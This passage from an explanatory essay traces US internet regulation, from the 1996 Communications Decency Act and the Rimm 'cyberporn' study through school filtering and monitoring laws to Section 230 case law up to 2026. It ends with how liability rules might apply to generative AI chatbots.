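Both have a point. Export law is normally meant to keep dangerous capabilities from foreign adversaries, so the order did not fully repurpose it. Taking a product off the domestic market is much harder to connect to that purpose. The technical consequences will probably be small, since the order lasted 19 days and did not require Anthropic to build a weaker model that other software might come to depend on.

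The effect on AI regulation may last longer. An executive order that same month called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government early access to their most capable models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concluded that the framework and the export order together amount to a licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reached the same conclusion and reported that the administration had finalized the framework in early August but declined to publish it. By contrast, the State Department published the conditions for 40-bit exports in its newsletter in 1992.

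## 1995 to 2000: The scare over online pornography and the Communications Decency Act

The Communications Decency Act of 1996 was Congress's first major attempt to keep sexual material on the internet away from children. A judge blocked one of its central provisions a week after President Clinton signed the law, and the Supreme Court struck those provisions down in 1997. Section 230, which Congress enacted in the same package, is still in force. The judges had suggested filtering software as a less restrictive alternative, and in 2000 Congress made it a condition of federal funding for schools and libraries.

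### The Senate votes

James Exon, a Democratic senator from Nebraska, introduced a first version of the bill in 1994 and tried again early in 1995. "The information superhighway should not become a red light district," he said, in a line quoted in the ACLU's *The ‘Magna Carta’ of Cyberspace Turns 20* (2017). (The ACLU, or American Civil Liberties Union, later led the lawsuit against the Act.)

Exon's main exhibit was a blue notebook of pornographic pictures that had been on the internet the week before. He offered to show it to any colleague who was thinking of voting no. According to the Congressional Record (1995), he argued that pornographers were posting free samples to attract paying customers, that children would find them at school or in the library, and that parents knew less about computers than their children did. He also repeated an estimate that up to 75 percent of computer owners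 were staying off the internet for fear of such material, though he admitted that he could not vouch for the figure.

Exon's opponents predicted most of what followed. Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont, who wanted the Justice Department to study the problem first, pointed out that Exon would have committed a felony under his own amendment by collecting the pictures in the notebook. Joe Biden, then a senator from Delaware, said internet messages went to so many people at once that banning anything a child might see amounted to a complete ban. He expected years of litigation because an earlier law against telephone pornography had taken ten years to get through the courts.

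The Justice Department objected too. In May it warned that one section of an earlier draft would have the "unintended consequences" of endangering court-ordered wiretaps, and Exon removed that section. In June it wrote that his revised draft would still regulate indecent speech between consenting adults, and that the newest version was even broader.

The Senate adopted the amendment on June 14, 1995, by 84 votes to 16.

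### What the Rimm study measured

Twelve days later, Senator Charles Grassley of Iowa told the Senate about a "remarkable study" from Carnegie Mellon University. He said that researchers had surveyed 900,000 images and that 83.5 percent of all computerized photographs on the internet were pornographic. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Internet Censorship Saga* (2005) reprints the speech. *Time* magazine made the same study the focus of its July 3 issue. The cover showed a wide-eyed child above the word "Cyberporn". Time's *Online Erotica* called the material "popular, pervasive and surprisingly perverse" in its subheading.

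Marty Rimm, an undergraduate in electrical engineering, wrote the study and published it in the *Georgetown Law Journal*, which law students edit. Grassley had combined two numbers from different places.

The larger number, 917,410, was a count of files listed by 101 adult bulletin boards. These were private services that customers dialed into by modem, usually for a fee, and most did not offer an internet connection. Rimm's team collected the boards' written descriptions of the files, sorted 292,114 of them with a computer dictionary of 3,823 words, and checked the descriptions against about 10,000 images. It did not look at most of the pictures. About half of the boards the team contacted required a copy of a driver's license from new customers, so many of the services in the main sample were already trying to keep children out.

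The 83.5 percent figure came from a separate look at Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups that people used mostly for text. It measured the share of pictures that were pornographic in the groups where users posted images, not how common pornography was on the rest of Usenet, let alone on the web.

Rimm's own figures imply that Usenet groups with pornographic pictures made up about 2.5 percent of traffic on the internet's main backbone, far below 83.5 percent. Usenet accounted for 11.5 percent of that traffic, and these groups carried 22 percent of Usenet's data but only about 3 percent of its messages, because picture files are large. *TIME Magazine's Moral Mazes*, from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), gave a figure below half of one percent. Critics reached that figure by multiplying 11.5 percent by 3 percent instead of 22 percent. This mixes a count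 of messages with a measure of data, so the higher figure is sounder.

Donna Hoffman, a professor at Vanderbilt University, told *Time*'s writer, Philip Elmer-DeWitt, about her doubts before the article appeared, but the magazine did not mention them. Mike Godwin, the EFF's lawyer, objected in *journoporn* that most of the data came from 68 adult bulletin boards. The R Street Institute's *The ‘cyberporn’ scare of 1995, and the early Web’s corrective power* recalls that he compared this to surveying Times Square's adult bookstores to describe the stock at Barnes & Noble. Wordyard (1995) reported on July 6 that anyone on the Well, an early online community, could watch the main participants argue. By July 10, Elmer-DeWitt had told ClariNews (1995) that the magazine should have reported the doubts and that he regretted not separating bulletin boards more clearly from the internet.

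Critics discredited the headline figure within about two weeks, but its effect on the Act is less clear. Broadband Breakfast's *A Short History of Online Free Speech, Part I* (2019) places the *Time* cover before the Act's origin, and MIT OpenCourseWare calls the scare a large factor in the Act's passage. But the Senate had already approved the bill by more than five to one, so the study can only have helped it through its later stages, before Congress gave final approval in February 1996.

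The alarm still fits the definition of a moral panic, even though the danger was real. Pornography was easy to find online, and the filters of the time could not recognize pictures. But senators based their votes on a notebook of selected examples and an estimate that their colleague could not confirm. The trial court later heard evidence that users seldom came across such material by accident.

### What the Act prohibited

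Congress held no hearings on these provisions before it passed them, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997). The Senate Judiciary Committee held a one-day hearing on "Cyberporn and Children", but only after the Senate vote. Leahy complained there that the Senate had gone in "willy-nilly".

The Act created two main offenses, each with a penalty of up to two years in prison.

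- **Indecent transmission.** It became a crime to knowingly send an "obscene or indecent" message to someone the sender knew was under 18.
- **Patently offensive display.** It became a crime to knowingly send such a person, or display online where a minor could see it, anything that depicted or described "sexual or excretory activities or organs" in terms "patently offensive as measured by contemporary community standards".

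Under *Miller v. California* (1973), "obscene" has a settled legal meaning that covers only works that appeal to a prurient interest in sex, depict sexual conduct defined by state law in a patently offensive way, and lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The First Amendment does not protect obscene material, and distributing it online was already a crime. The Act did not define "indecent," which covers much more, including material that adults have a constitutional right to read and publish. The House and Senate negotiators who agreed on the final text rejected amendments that would have limited the ban to material "harmful to minors" or exempted works of redeeming value.

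A service had two defenses. It could show that it had taken "good faith, reasonable, effective, and appropriate actions" to keep minors out, or that it had required a verified credit card, a debit account, or an adult access code or identification number.

Some members of the House thought parents could already protect their children with software and the Senate's approach would produce many lawsuits. Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden proposed an alternative that became Section 230, and the House approved it by 420 votes to 4. Cox and Wyden had meant it to replace Exon's amendment, but the final law contained both.

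### Reno v. ACLU

The ACLU and 19 other organizations and individuals sued on February 8, 1996, the day Clinton signed the law. The ACLU's lawyers had looked for plaintiffs whose websites were frank enough to be at risk but too valuable for a judge to want to punish, such as Planned Parenthood and Stop Prisoner Rape. To qualify as a plaintiff itself, the ACLU posted a Supreme Court opinion that reprinted George Carlin's comedy routine about seven dirty words, and invited visitors to guess the words before reading it. Apple, Microsoft, America Online and the American Library Association joined a second suit.

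Three judges in Philadelphia blocked the challenged provisions in June 1996, and the government appealed. It relied partly on a 1978 decision that let federal regulators penalize a radio station for broadcasting a George Carlin comedy routine in the afternoon. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that broadcasting was different because it had a long history of regulation, used scarce frequencies and could take listeners by surprise. The Court found that none of this applied to the internet, so speech there deserved full constitutional protection.

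Justice John Paul Stevens's majority opinion criticized the Act as vague because it used two different undefined standards and did not explain how they related to each other. A speaker could not be sure that a serious discussion of birth control, homosexuality or prison rape was legal, and a person facing two years in prison would tend to keep quiet. The government answered that "patently offensive" came from the *Miller* test. Stevens replied that one part of a three-part definition may be vague when it stands alone. He gave the example of the word "trunk", which might mean luggage, a swimming suit or the base of a tree, but is clear in a three-part description of a gray animal. The Court treated vagueness as one reason the law restricted too much speech, and did not decide whether the vagueness was a separate constitutional violation.

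The Act burdened speech between adults because almost any public forum included minors. The government argued that adults remained free to talk to each other, since the Act applied only when a sender knew that a minor was present. But someone who sent an indecent message to a chat group of 100 people could be charged with knowing that at least one was under 18. An opponent could silence a discussion by announcing that his 17-year-old was reading it. Because messages reached a national audience, the most easily offended community would set the standard for everyone. Stevens gave the example of a parent who emails birth-control information to a 17-year-old at college and could go to prison if people in the college town found it offensive.

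The defenses could have saved the Act if websites had been able to tell adults from children. The trial court had found no effective way to establish anyone's age in email, newsgroups or chat rooms. A website could ask for a credit card, but it could verify the card only by processing a purchase or paying an agency, and the cost would have forced many noncommercial sites to close. Adults without a card would have lost access. Passwords were expensive to administer and discouraged visitors. The online magazine HotWired had received many complaints about its registration, which required only a name, an email address and a password.

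Commercial pornographers, however, already took credit cards, so the defense would have protected the businesses that had alarmed Congress most while leaving AIDS educators and small publishers exposed. The government also had no evidence that cards and passwords kept minors out. These findings were about the technology of 1996, so the result could change if age checks became cheaper and more reliable.

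A law that restricts speech because of its content must not burden more speech than necessary. The Court listed less restrictive options, such as labeling indecent material so that parents could block it, exempting works of artistic or educational value, and treating commercial websites differently from chat rooms. It also relied on the trial court's finding that reasonably effective software for parents would "soon be widely available". This forecast was rather generous, since the software could not yet screen images.

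All nine justices agreed that the display provision was unconstitutional as written. Two of them, Sandra Day O'Connor and William Rehnquist, would have kept the transmission offense for cases where the sender knows that every recipient is a minor.

Following the Act's severability clause, the Court then cut only the words "or indecent" from the first offense and left the ban on obscene messages standing. Section 230 was never at risk, because it was a separate section that nobody had challenged. Congress had not made its protection for online services depend on the new crimes surviving.

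The courts acted so early that nobody can measure how much lawful speech the Act would have suppressed. The ACLU's examples show that the wording covered valuable material, but the ACLU's lawyers had chosen them for that purpose. The benefits to children are also hard to identify, and the Justice Department had told Congress during the debate that existing law already let it prosecute online obscenity, child pornography and the solicitation of minors.

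### From voluntary filters to required ones

Filtering software had been the opponents' best argument against the Act. Judge Dolores Sloviter, who presided in Philadelphia, wrote that Congress could have supported tools for "parents, schools, and libraries" to screen material themselves. Soon after the victory, the coalition began to split over those tools. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, the ACLU warned in August 1997 that rating and blocking schemes could themselves become a form of censorship, and that readers might never learn what a filter had hidden. Supporters replied that filters gave families a choice without involving the government.

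Congress passed a second criminal ban, the Child Online Protection Act, in 1998. After that law met setbacks in court, Congress passed the Children's Internet Protection Act in December 2000. Schools and libraries that accept certain federal money, including discounts on internet access under the E-rate program, must use filters that block obscene pictures, child pornography and, on computers used by minors, pictures harmful to minors. Schools must also have a safety policy that includes "monitoring the online activities of minors".

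Making the rule a condition of federal funding made it much easier to defend. In 2002 a trial court found that filters wrongly blocked at least tens of thousands of web pages, and it struck down the library provisions. The Supreme Court reversed by six to three in *United States v. American Library Association* (2003). The lead opinion rested on three grounds: libraries had always chosen what to stock, Congress could set conditions on its own subsidies, and an adult who ran into a blocked page could ask a librarian to unblock it.

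### How much the filters overblock

The best early measurement of filtering software is *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?* (Richardson, Resnick and colleagues, 2002), which tested seven products on some 3,000 health sites and 500 pornographic ones. At the least restrictive setting, the products blocked 87 percent of the pornography and only 1.4 percent of the health sites, but they blocked about 10 percent of the health sites found with some search terms, such as "condoms" or "gay". At the most restrictive setting, the share of pornography blocked rose only to 91 percent, while the share of health sites blocked rose to 24 percent.

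Most of the overblocking therefore came from the settings administrators chose. The Act requires schools to block only certain kinds of pictures, but many also block text, social media or whole categories of lawful websites. This looks like over-compliance, since a school that blocks too little risks losing its funding and angering parents, while a student who cannot open a page usually gives up. Schools also have other reasons to block sites, such as keeping games and videos out of class.

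Later evidence suggests that the problem continued. In 2024 the news site The Markup examined records from 16 school districts and found that filters had blocked suicide-prevention and sex-education sites as well as pages that students needed for homework. These examples do not establish an error rate, and nobody seems to have repeated the 2002 test on modern school filters at a similar scale.

The 2002 figures also show that filters did much of what Congress wanted on the computers where schools and libraries installed them. They don't show whether teenagers saw less pornography overall. *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (Przybylski and Nash, 2018) found that home filters made little practical difference to what European teenagers encountered. School filters may do even less now that most students carry a phone.

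### From filtering to monitoring

Congress did not define "monitoring" in the 2000 law, so the word could mean a teacher walking around a computer room. Congress did anticipate fears of surveillance, and it included a disclaimer that nothing in the Act requires schools or libraries to track the internet use of any identifiable person. But the disclaimer does not prohibit tracking, and companies such as GoGuardian, Securly and Gaggle went on to sell software that records individual students' searches or scans their documents and messages. Some of this software uses AI to look for signs of self-harm, violence or bullying and alerts the school.

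In *Hidden Harms* (2022), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, reported that 89 percent of the teachers it surveyed said their school used monitoring software. It is hard to establish how far the Children's Internet Protection Act caused this. Vendors advertise their products as a way to comply with the Act, and some school officials have cited it as a reason for buying them. In a 2022 report on four of the companies, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ed Markey asked the Federal Communications Commission, which runs E-rate, to clarify what monitoring the Act requires. But the software spread fastest after schools handed out laptops during the COVID-19 pandemic, and worries about suicide and school shootings had already created demand. The Act probably gave schools a legal justification and a budget category for software that many would have bought anyway.

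Schools and vendors have a serious case for these products, because counselors cannot read everything that students write, and some students type into a search engine or an online document what they will not tell an adult. School staff interviewed for the RAND study *Artificial Intelligence–Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (Ayer et al., 2023) described alerts that had led them to students in immediate danger whom nobody had noticed. These accounts can show that an alert was useful in one case, but they leave out the students whom the software missed and those it flagged by mistake. The study found almost no evidence on how accurate the systems were or whether they reduced suicide overall.

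In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle's monitoring software flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, the Associated Press reported in 2025. More than 200 were false alarms from homework. In the *Hidden Harms* survey, 44 percent of teachers reported that police had contacted at least one student because of something monitoring software flagged. The Associated Press also described a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whom police arrested over a joke in a school chat. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had not used the product as intended and should have treated the joke as a "teachable moment".

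## 1996 to 2026: How Section 230 became a general shield for platforms

Congressmen Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden wrote Section 230 so that online services would not be penalized for moderating. In May 1995, a New York judge had ruled that a service could be liable for any libel its users posted, because it had tried to remove some of their posts. Over the next decade or so, courts turned Section 230 into a defense against almost any civil claim over users' posts, even when a service knew about the harm or made no attempt to moderate. Judges have since begun to narrow that defense, and members of both parties want to repeal the law.

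### Why moderating was risky

Under the traditional law of libel, anyone who repeated a false accusation was as liable as the person who first made it. This became impractical once newspapers filled their pages with stories telegraphed by agencies such as the Associated Press. During the twentieth century, American courts relaxed the rule for businesses that only passed on other people's words (Dickinson, 2025, *Section 230*). Such a business was liable only if it was at fault, for example by knowingly distributing a defamatory story.

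A federal judge applied the same approach to the internet in *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991). CompuServe, an early online service, carried a newsletter called Rumorville, which had called a competitor a "start-up scam". The competitor's owner sued. CompuServe had licensed the newsletter from another company, and the judge treated CompuServe as a distributor, like a bookshop. He dismissed the claim because CompuServe neither knew nor had reason to know about the statements.

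Prodigy, CompuServe's main rival, advertised itself as a service for families. It had rules against insults and bad taste, and it screened messages for offensive language. In 1994 an anonymous user of its financial bulletin board accused Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage, of fraud. The accusation was sound, and the firm's founder, Jordan Belfort, later went to prison for securities fraud. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), the judge held that Prodigy's screening made it a publisher, so it could be liable for the post even if it had not known about it.

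Together, the two rulings favored the less careful company. A service that deleted nothing was liable only for posts it knew about, while one that deleted some posts was liable for all the rest. *Stratton Oakmont* was a single trial judge's decision and bound no other court, but any company with a moderation policy had reason to worry about it.

### The two protections

Cox had used both services and preferred Prodigy. In his memoir of the drafting, *Section 230* (Cox 2022), he recalls learning of the ruling from news reports and deciding with Wyden that the law should not punish good-faith moderation. The provision they wrote has two main parts.

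- **Subsection (c)(1)** bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of "information provided by another information content provider".
- **Subsection (c)(2)** protects "any action voluntarily taken in good faith" to restrict material that the service considers obscene, violent, harassing "or otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material.

An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the material. A newspaper is therefore liable for its own articles online, but not for readers' comments on them. Section 230 has never blocked federal prosecutions or copyright claims, and Congress added an exception for some sex-trafficking cases in 2018.

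Subsection (c)(1) does not mention knowledge, so it left open what should happen when someone tells a service about a harmful post and the service leaves it up.

### Zeran v. America Online

Six days after the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, an anonymous user of America Online (AOL) advertised T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack. The user told buyers to call Ken at a Seattle phone number. The number belonged to Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts and was soon receiving an abusive call about every two minutes. He complained to AOL, which removed the advertisement, but new ones appeared.

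Zeran sued AOL for responding too slowly. He argued that (c)(1) stopped courts from treating AOL as a publisher but left it liable as a distributor, like a bookshop that keeps selling a libelous book after a warning. In November 1997 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighboring states, rejected this argument. The judges reasoned that distributing a libel is one way of publishing it, so (c)(1) covered distributors too.

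The judges also considered that, under Zeran's rule, a service would have to investigate or delete a post after each complaint, and deleting would be easier. Anyone who disliked a post could then get rid of it by complaining, which lawyers call a heckler's veto. The judges chose to prevent this over-compliance by leaving people like Zeran with a claim only against the post's author. In Zeran's case the author was anonymous, and he could not identify them.

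Other courts extended *Zeran* by applying (c)(1) to services that made no effort to moderate, which left (c)(2) with little practical use. Frank Easterbrook, an appeals judge, observed in 2003 that this reading made companies "indifferent to the content of information they host or transmit". Courts also dismissed claims that had little to do with publishing. In 2019 the Second Circuit, the appeals court in New York, ruled against a man who argued that the dating app Grindr lacked basic safety features. His former boyfriend had impersonated him on the app and sent strangers to his home for sex. Dickinson considers each of these expansions defensible from the text but questionable, and thinks judges made them largely to help a young industry grow.

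### Rules that depend on knowledge

Congress chose a different rule for copyright in 1998. Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects a host from damages only if the host promptly removes infringing material it knows about. The copyright owner sends a notice that identifies the work and the copy, and the host takes the copy down and tells the user. If the user objects, the host restores the copy after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues.

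Courts have held that a host must know about particular copies and that a general awareness of infringement is not enough, as *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) notes. The paper adds that people have abused the notices. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a sample of more than 1,800 takedown requests, mostly automated ones sent to Google's search engine. In about 4 percent, the material did not match the work the owner claimed, and more than a quarter raised other doubts about their validity. The judges in *Zeran* therefore had a point, although copyright is an easier case than libel, because a host can compare two songs but has no practical way to find out whether a restaurant really had mice.

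The European Union applied a similar rule to all kinds of illegal material in its E-Commerce Directive of 2000 and kept it in the Digital Services Act of 2022.

| Law | Claims covered | What a host must do once it knows |
|---|---|---|
| Section 230, as read in *Zeran* | Most civil claims, except copyright | Nothing |
| Section 512 | Copyright | Remove the copy promptly to keep its protection |
| EU rule | Illegal material of all kinds | Remove the material or block access promptly to keep its protection |

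Under the 2022 act, a host also does not lose its protection merely because it voluntarily looks for illegal material. Congress could have solved the *Stratton Oakmont* problem the same way without protecting companies that ignored complaints.

### What researchers have measured

Supporters often credit Section 230 with creating the modern internet. Review sites, forums and social networks would understandably be reluctant to open if any post could lead to a lawsuit. The provision's effect is hard to measure, though, because it took effect nationwide on one day, when few such companies existed.

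The best-known figures come from the Copia Institute's *Don't Shoot The Message Board* (2019), which the technology trade group NetChoice released. It compared American internet platforms with those in the European Union and concluded that Section 230 had probably produced two to three times as much total investment. American platforms were five times as likely to raise more than $10 million in venture capital, and nearly ten times as likely to raise more than $100 million.

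These ratios cannot isolate the effect of Section 230, because the United States also has a larger venture capital industry and a single large market with one main language. Techdirt's *Don't Shoot The Message Board* acknowledges that many other factors matter and that the study was not definitive. In Argentina, stronger protection for platforms had brought no obvious rush of investment.

Germany offers a somewhat better comparison, closer to a natural experiment. Its Network Enforcement Act of 2017 required large platforms to remove illegal posts quickly. The Copia Institute's *The Unintended Consequences of Internet Regulation* (2023) reports that investment in German social media companies appears to have fallen significantly relative to Britain and France. But a few large deals can change one country's total, and the German law created new duties and fines as well as limiting protection.

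Other figures are forecasts. Project DISCO, an industry-backed blog, cited a study by the consultancy NERA and the Internet Association, a trade group, which predicted that weaker protection could reduce economic output by $440 billion and employment by 4.25 million jobs every decade. The blog also reported that 71 percent of investors in a poll would be uncomfortable investing in intermediaries under weaker rules. The forecast depends on its assumptions, and the poll measured investors' expectations rather than their behavior. None of this research measures how many companies founders started, or gave up on, because of liability law.

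Court records provide firmer evidence about litigation. Ardia's *Free Speech Savior or Shield for Scoundrels* (2010) examined the decisions from Section 230's first thirteen years and found that more than a third of the claims survived a Section 230 defense. Courts took almost a year on average to rule on the defense, so even the companies that won had paid lawyers for months. *Understanding Section 230 & the Impact of Litigation on Small Providers* (2022) reports that liability from lawsuits is proportionately ten times as high for businesses with less than $1 million in revenue as for those with more than $50 million.

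Evidence about Section 230's effect on moderation and harm is weaker. The law makes it legally safer for large platforms to delete posts, and they delete enormous numbers of them, but they would have reasons to do so anyway because advertisers and most users dislike abuse. In 2020 the Justice Department concluded that broad readings of the provision had reduced platforms' incentives to deal with illegal activity, but it did not estimate how much illegal activity resulted.

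Critics also cite the CyberTipline, a reporting service for child sexual exploitation run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. It received about 4,500 reports in 1998 and more than 36 million in 2023. The harm is grave, but these totals do not show how much of it Section 230 caused. Internet use grew enormously over the same period, and because platforms must report the exploitation they find, companies that search harder file more reports.

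### Two accounts of what Congress meant

Cox and Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at the Catholic University of America, disagree about whether courts have applied Section 230 as Congress intended. Cox writes that "for the most part, courts have gotten it right". In his view, Congress saw that no website could check everything its users posted, so it made the people who wrote the posts liable instead. He denies that the provision was a temporary favor to a young industry or half of a bargain with Senator Exon, whose indecency rules the Supreme Court struck down.

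Cox thinks some courts made mistakes. One was a 2018 ruling by California's highest court that let Yelp ignore an order to remove a review that a judge had found defamatory. Another was a 2003 case in which the Ninth Circuit treated the operator of a one-man website as a mere host, although he had edited a defamatory email and added to it. Cox wants courts to apply the definition of a content provider as written, since it already denies protection to a site that helps create unlawful material.

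In her testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, *Children's Safety in the Digital Era*, Leary (2025) presents Section 230 as a limited measure that grew out of a debate about protecting children. Congress put it in the law's "Obscenity and Violence" title and headed it "Protection for Private Blocking and Screening of Offensive Material". The section does not contain the word "immunity". She argues that technology companies promised to build tools to protect families, then persuaded courts, starting with *Zeran*, to give them "de facto near absolute immunity". In a 2024 case she describes, a trial judge held that Section 230 barred a trafficking victim's claim that websites had received videos of her abuse as a child.

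Leary also objects to how early these cases end. Judges often dismiss them before discovery, the stage when each side must hand over documents, so victims never find out what a company knew.

Cox and Leary also differ on lobbying. Cox recalls that no company or lobbyist contacted him or Wyden. Leary cites 1995 newspaper reports that online companies came to the Capitol and that a trade group demonstrated filters to congressional staff. Both could be right if the industry had no part in the first draft but supported the bill later. But Cox was writing 27 years after the event, and people's accounts of their own purposes tend to change with time, as Merton warned.

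The statute's list of purposes supports parts of both accounts. Congress wanted an internet market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation" and wanted to remove obstacles to tools that help parents block material. Protecting companies that moderate serves both aims, but protecting a company that knowingly leaves a libel in place serves only the first, and the list does not mention it. In 2002 a House committee wrote that courts had interpreted the provision correctly, and cited *Zeran* as an example. That supports Cox's account, but it is weak evidence of what a different Congress wanted in 1996. Congress intended the growth of services built on users' posts, but the protection for companies that never tried to moderate looks unintended, because the sponsors had set out to encourage moderation.

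### Claims about design

The Ninth Circuit began to limit the defense in 2008, in a case about Roommates.com, a site for finding housemates. The site required users to state their sex and sexual orientation and whether they had children, and fair-housing groups said this led to illegal discrimination. The court held that the site had helped to create the answers by requiring them.

In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the same court considered a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. Three young men had died in a car that reached more than 100 miles an hour, and the parents of two of them argued that the filter encouraged reckless driving. The court let the case continue because Snap could have removed the filter without reading or deleting anyone's messages. *Rebooting Internet Immunity* (Dickinson, 2021) proposed a similar test for all cases. Courts would dismiss a claim if a company could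 avoid liability only by moderating what users post, and allow it if redesigning the product would have prevented the harm.

This test is hard to apply to recommendation algorithms, which choose posts for each user. Redesigning the algorithm changes which posts people see, so it is partly moderation. In 2019 the Second Circuit held that Section 230 protected Facebook's algorithms from a suit by families of people attacked by Hamas. The Third Circuit disagreed in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). A ten-year-old girl had died attempting the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they faint, after TikTok recommended a video of it to her. The court reasoned that a platform's choice of what to recommend is its own speech, which Section 230 does not cover. It relied on a Supreme Court opinion from earlier that year that treated curating feeds as expression under the First Amendment.

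The Ninth Circuit has declined to follow them. In *Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026), a nonprecedential decision from November, three of its judges held that Section 230 barred a trafficking victim's claim that Instagram's algorithms connected traffickers with vulnerable people. The court also rejected a suit over Facebook's role in the genocide of Rohingya Muslims in Myanmar, and the plaintiffs asked the full court to rehear it, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*. It still applies Section 230 when a platform closes a user's account, as Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban* reported. The Supreme Court heard a case about YouTube's recommendations in 2023 but decided it on grounds other than Section 230.

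Plaintiffs have had more success with claims that social media is addictive. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman's mental health. Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict under Section 230, arguing that she was addicted to what other people had posted, not to the platforms (Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). Her case depends on separating the harm done by features such as endless scrolling from the harm done by the posts.

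### The 2026 ruling and the cost of a lawsuit

In thousands of similar suits before a federal court in California, states, school districts and families allege that Meta's platforms encourage addiction and fail to check users' ages. The trial judge dismissed some claims under Section 230 but let others continue. Meta appealed at once, and the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal on August 10, 2026, in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (reprinted by FindLaw).

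In federal court, a party that loses a ruling normally cannot appeal until the whole case is over. One exception covers immunity from suit, a right not to go through a trial at all, because a trial would destroy that right even if the defendant won. The panel held that Section 230 is instead a defense to liability, which is a reason for the defendant to win that an appeals court can still enforce after the trial.

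Meta had relied on a sentence in the statute that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state laws. The judges read this as a rule about which state laws apply. They thought Congress was unlikely to have created a right to avoid trial in a sentence that negotiators added late, among what the negotiators' report called "minor modifications". They also noted that Congress had explicitly granted immunity from suit in other laws. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

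Cope (2026), an EFF lawyer, warned in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that large and small services would find it harder to end lawsuits early, and objected that the panel had treated part of the statute as redundant. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) complained that the court had dismissed its own earlier references to "immunity from suit" as loose language.

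An example illustrates their concern about small services. Suppose a trial judge wrongly rejects a small forum's Section 230 defense. If the forum can appeal immediately, it can end the case for $100,000. Otherwise it must spend $1 million on discovery and a trial before an appeals court will correct the mistake, and American courts seldom make the loser pay the winner's lawyers. Meta can afford to wait for its appeal, but the forum would save money by settling a worthless claim for $500,000, and even more by deleting the post as soon as someone threatened to sue.

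Still, the ruling took away less than its critics suggested. The Ninth Circuit had never decided that companies could appeal these orders immediately, so not many small services can have relied on such appeals. Trial judges can still dismiss a weak case before discovery, and they can permit an early appeal. Meta had asked to appeal early on one group of claims, and the judge refused.

Immediate appeals also delay plaintiffs' cases and add to their legal expenses. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) described the decision as a blow to Meta and other large companies, which must now wait for the trial court to finish before appealing. EPIC, a privacy group, had supported the plaintiffs. The Ninth Circuit also refused to delay the first federal trial, and jury selection was due to begin two days later, according to The Next Web's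 *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* (2026).

### The campaign for repeal

Members of Congress have proposed dozens of changes to Section 230. Many Republicans have complained that platforms remove too much content, and many Democrats that they remove too little. In 2024 the leaders of the House commerce committee published a draft bill that would have ended the provision on December 31, 2025, unless Congress agreed on a replacement. Senators Lindsey Graham, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, later introduced a bill that would repeal Section 230 two years after the bill became law. Such sunset clauses are meant to force the companies to negotiate, since they would lose all of the provision's protection if talks failed.

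The design cases show that Graham overstated the protection when he told Fox News in 2026 that social media was the only industry he knew of with "absolute legal immunity". Wyden, now a senator, credits Section 230 with helping Wikipedia and the social network Bluesky develop, and said that to get rid of it "you're going to have to roll over me".

Repeal would not simply give either side what it wants. The First Amendment would still protect most decisions to remove posts, so platforms could go on deleting political speech. Cox expects courts to return to the choice that *Cubby* and *Stratton Oakmont* created, between vetting everything and moderating nothing. That is possible but far from certain, because *Stratton Oakmont* never bound other courts and judges might extend the older protection for distributors to services that moderate. Courts would need years to settle the matter, and the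 uncertainty would be hardest on small services.

### Who supplies a chatbot's words

Generative AI raises a problem that Congress did not have to consider when it passed Section 230. A search engine that quotes a web page passes on someone else's words, but a chatbot composes new sentences from patterns in its training data, and some of them are false. ChatGPT 3.5, for example, produced a statement that Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets, when he had only written about the subject. Henderson and colleagues, including Lemley, examined how Section 230 might apply to different designs of generative AI.

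A basic language model would probably get little protection from Section 230, because the harmful sentence may appear nowhere in its training data. A system that only quotes existing pages has a much better case, since courts have protected the short extracts in Google's search results. Such a system can still give wrong answers, as one did when it answered a question about what to do during a seizure with text from a medical site's list of things not to do. Many chatbots fall between these two designs. They look up sources and paraphrase them, sometimes adding claims that no source contains.

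Safety work can weaken a developer's defense. To make a model less harmful, companies hire people to write good answers and rate bad ones, then train the model on the results. The more a company shapes the answers in this way, the more it looks like their author. The defense is all or nothing for any particular statement. A company that had no part in creating it is fully protected, while one that helped to create it has no protection at all. A developer could therefore be safer copying a dangerous passage about suicide word for word than training its model to write something better, if the training sometimes fails. Prodigy was in much the same position in 1995. (Copyright law pushes the other way, because a system that copies long passages has a weaker claim to fair use.)

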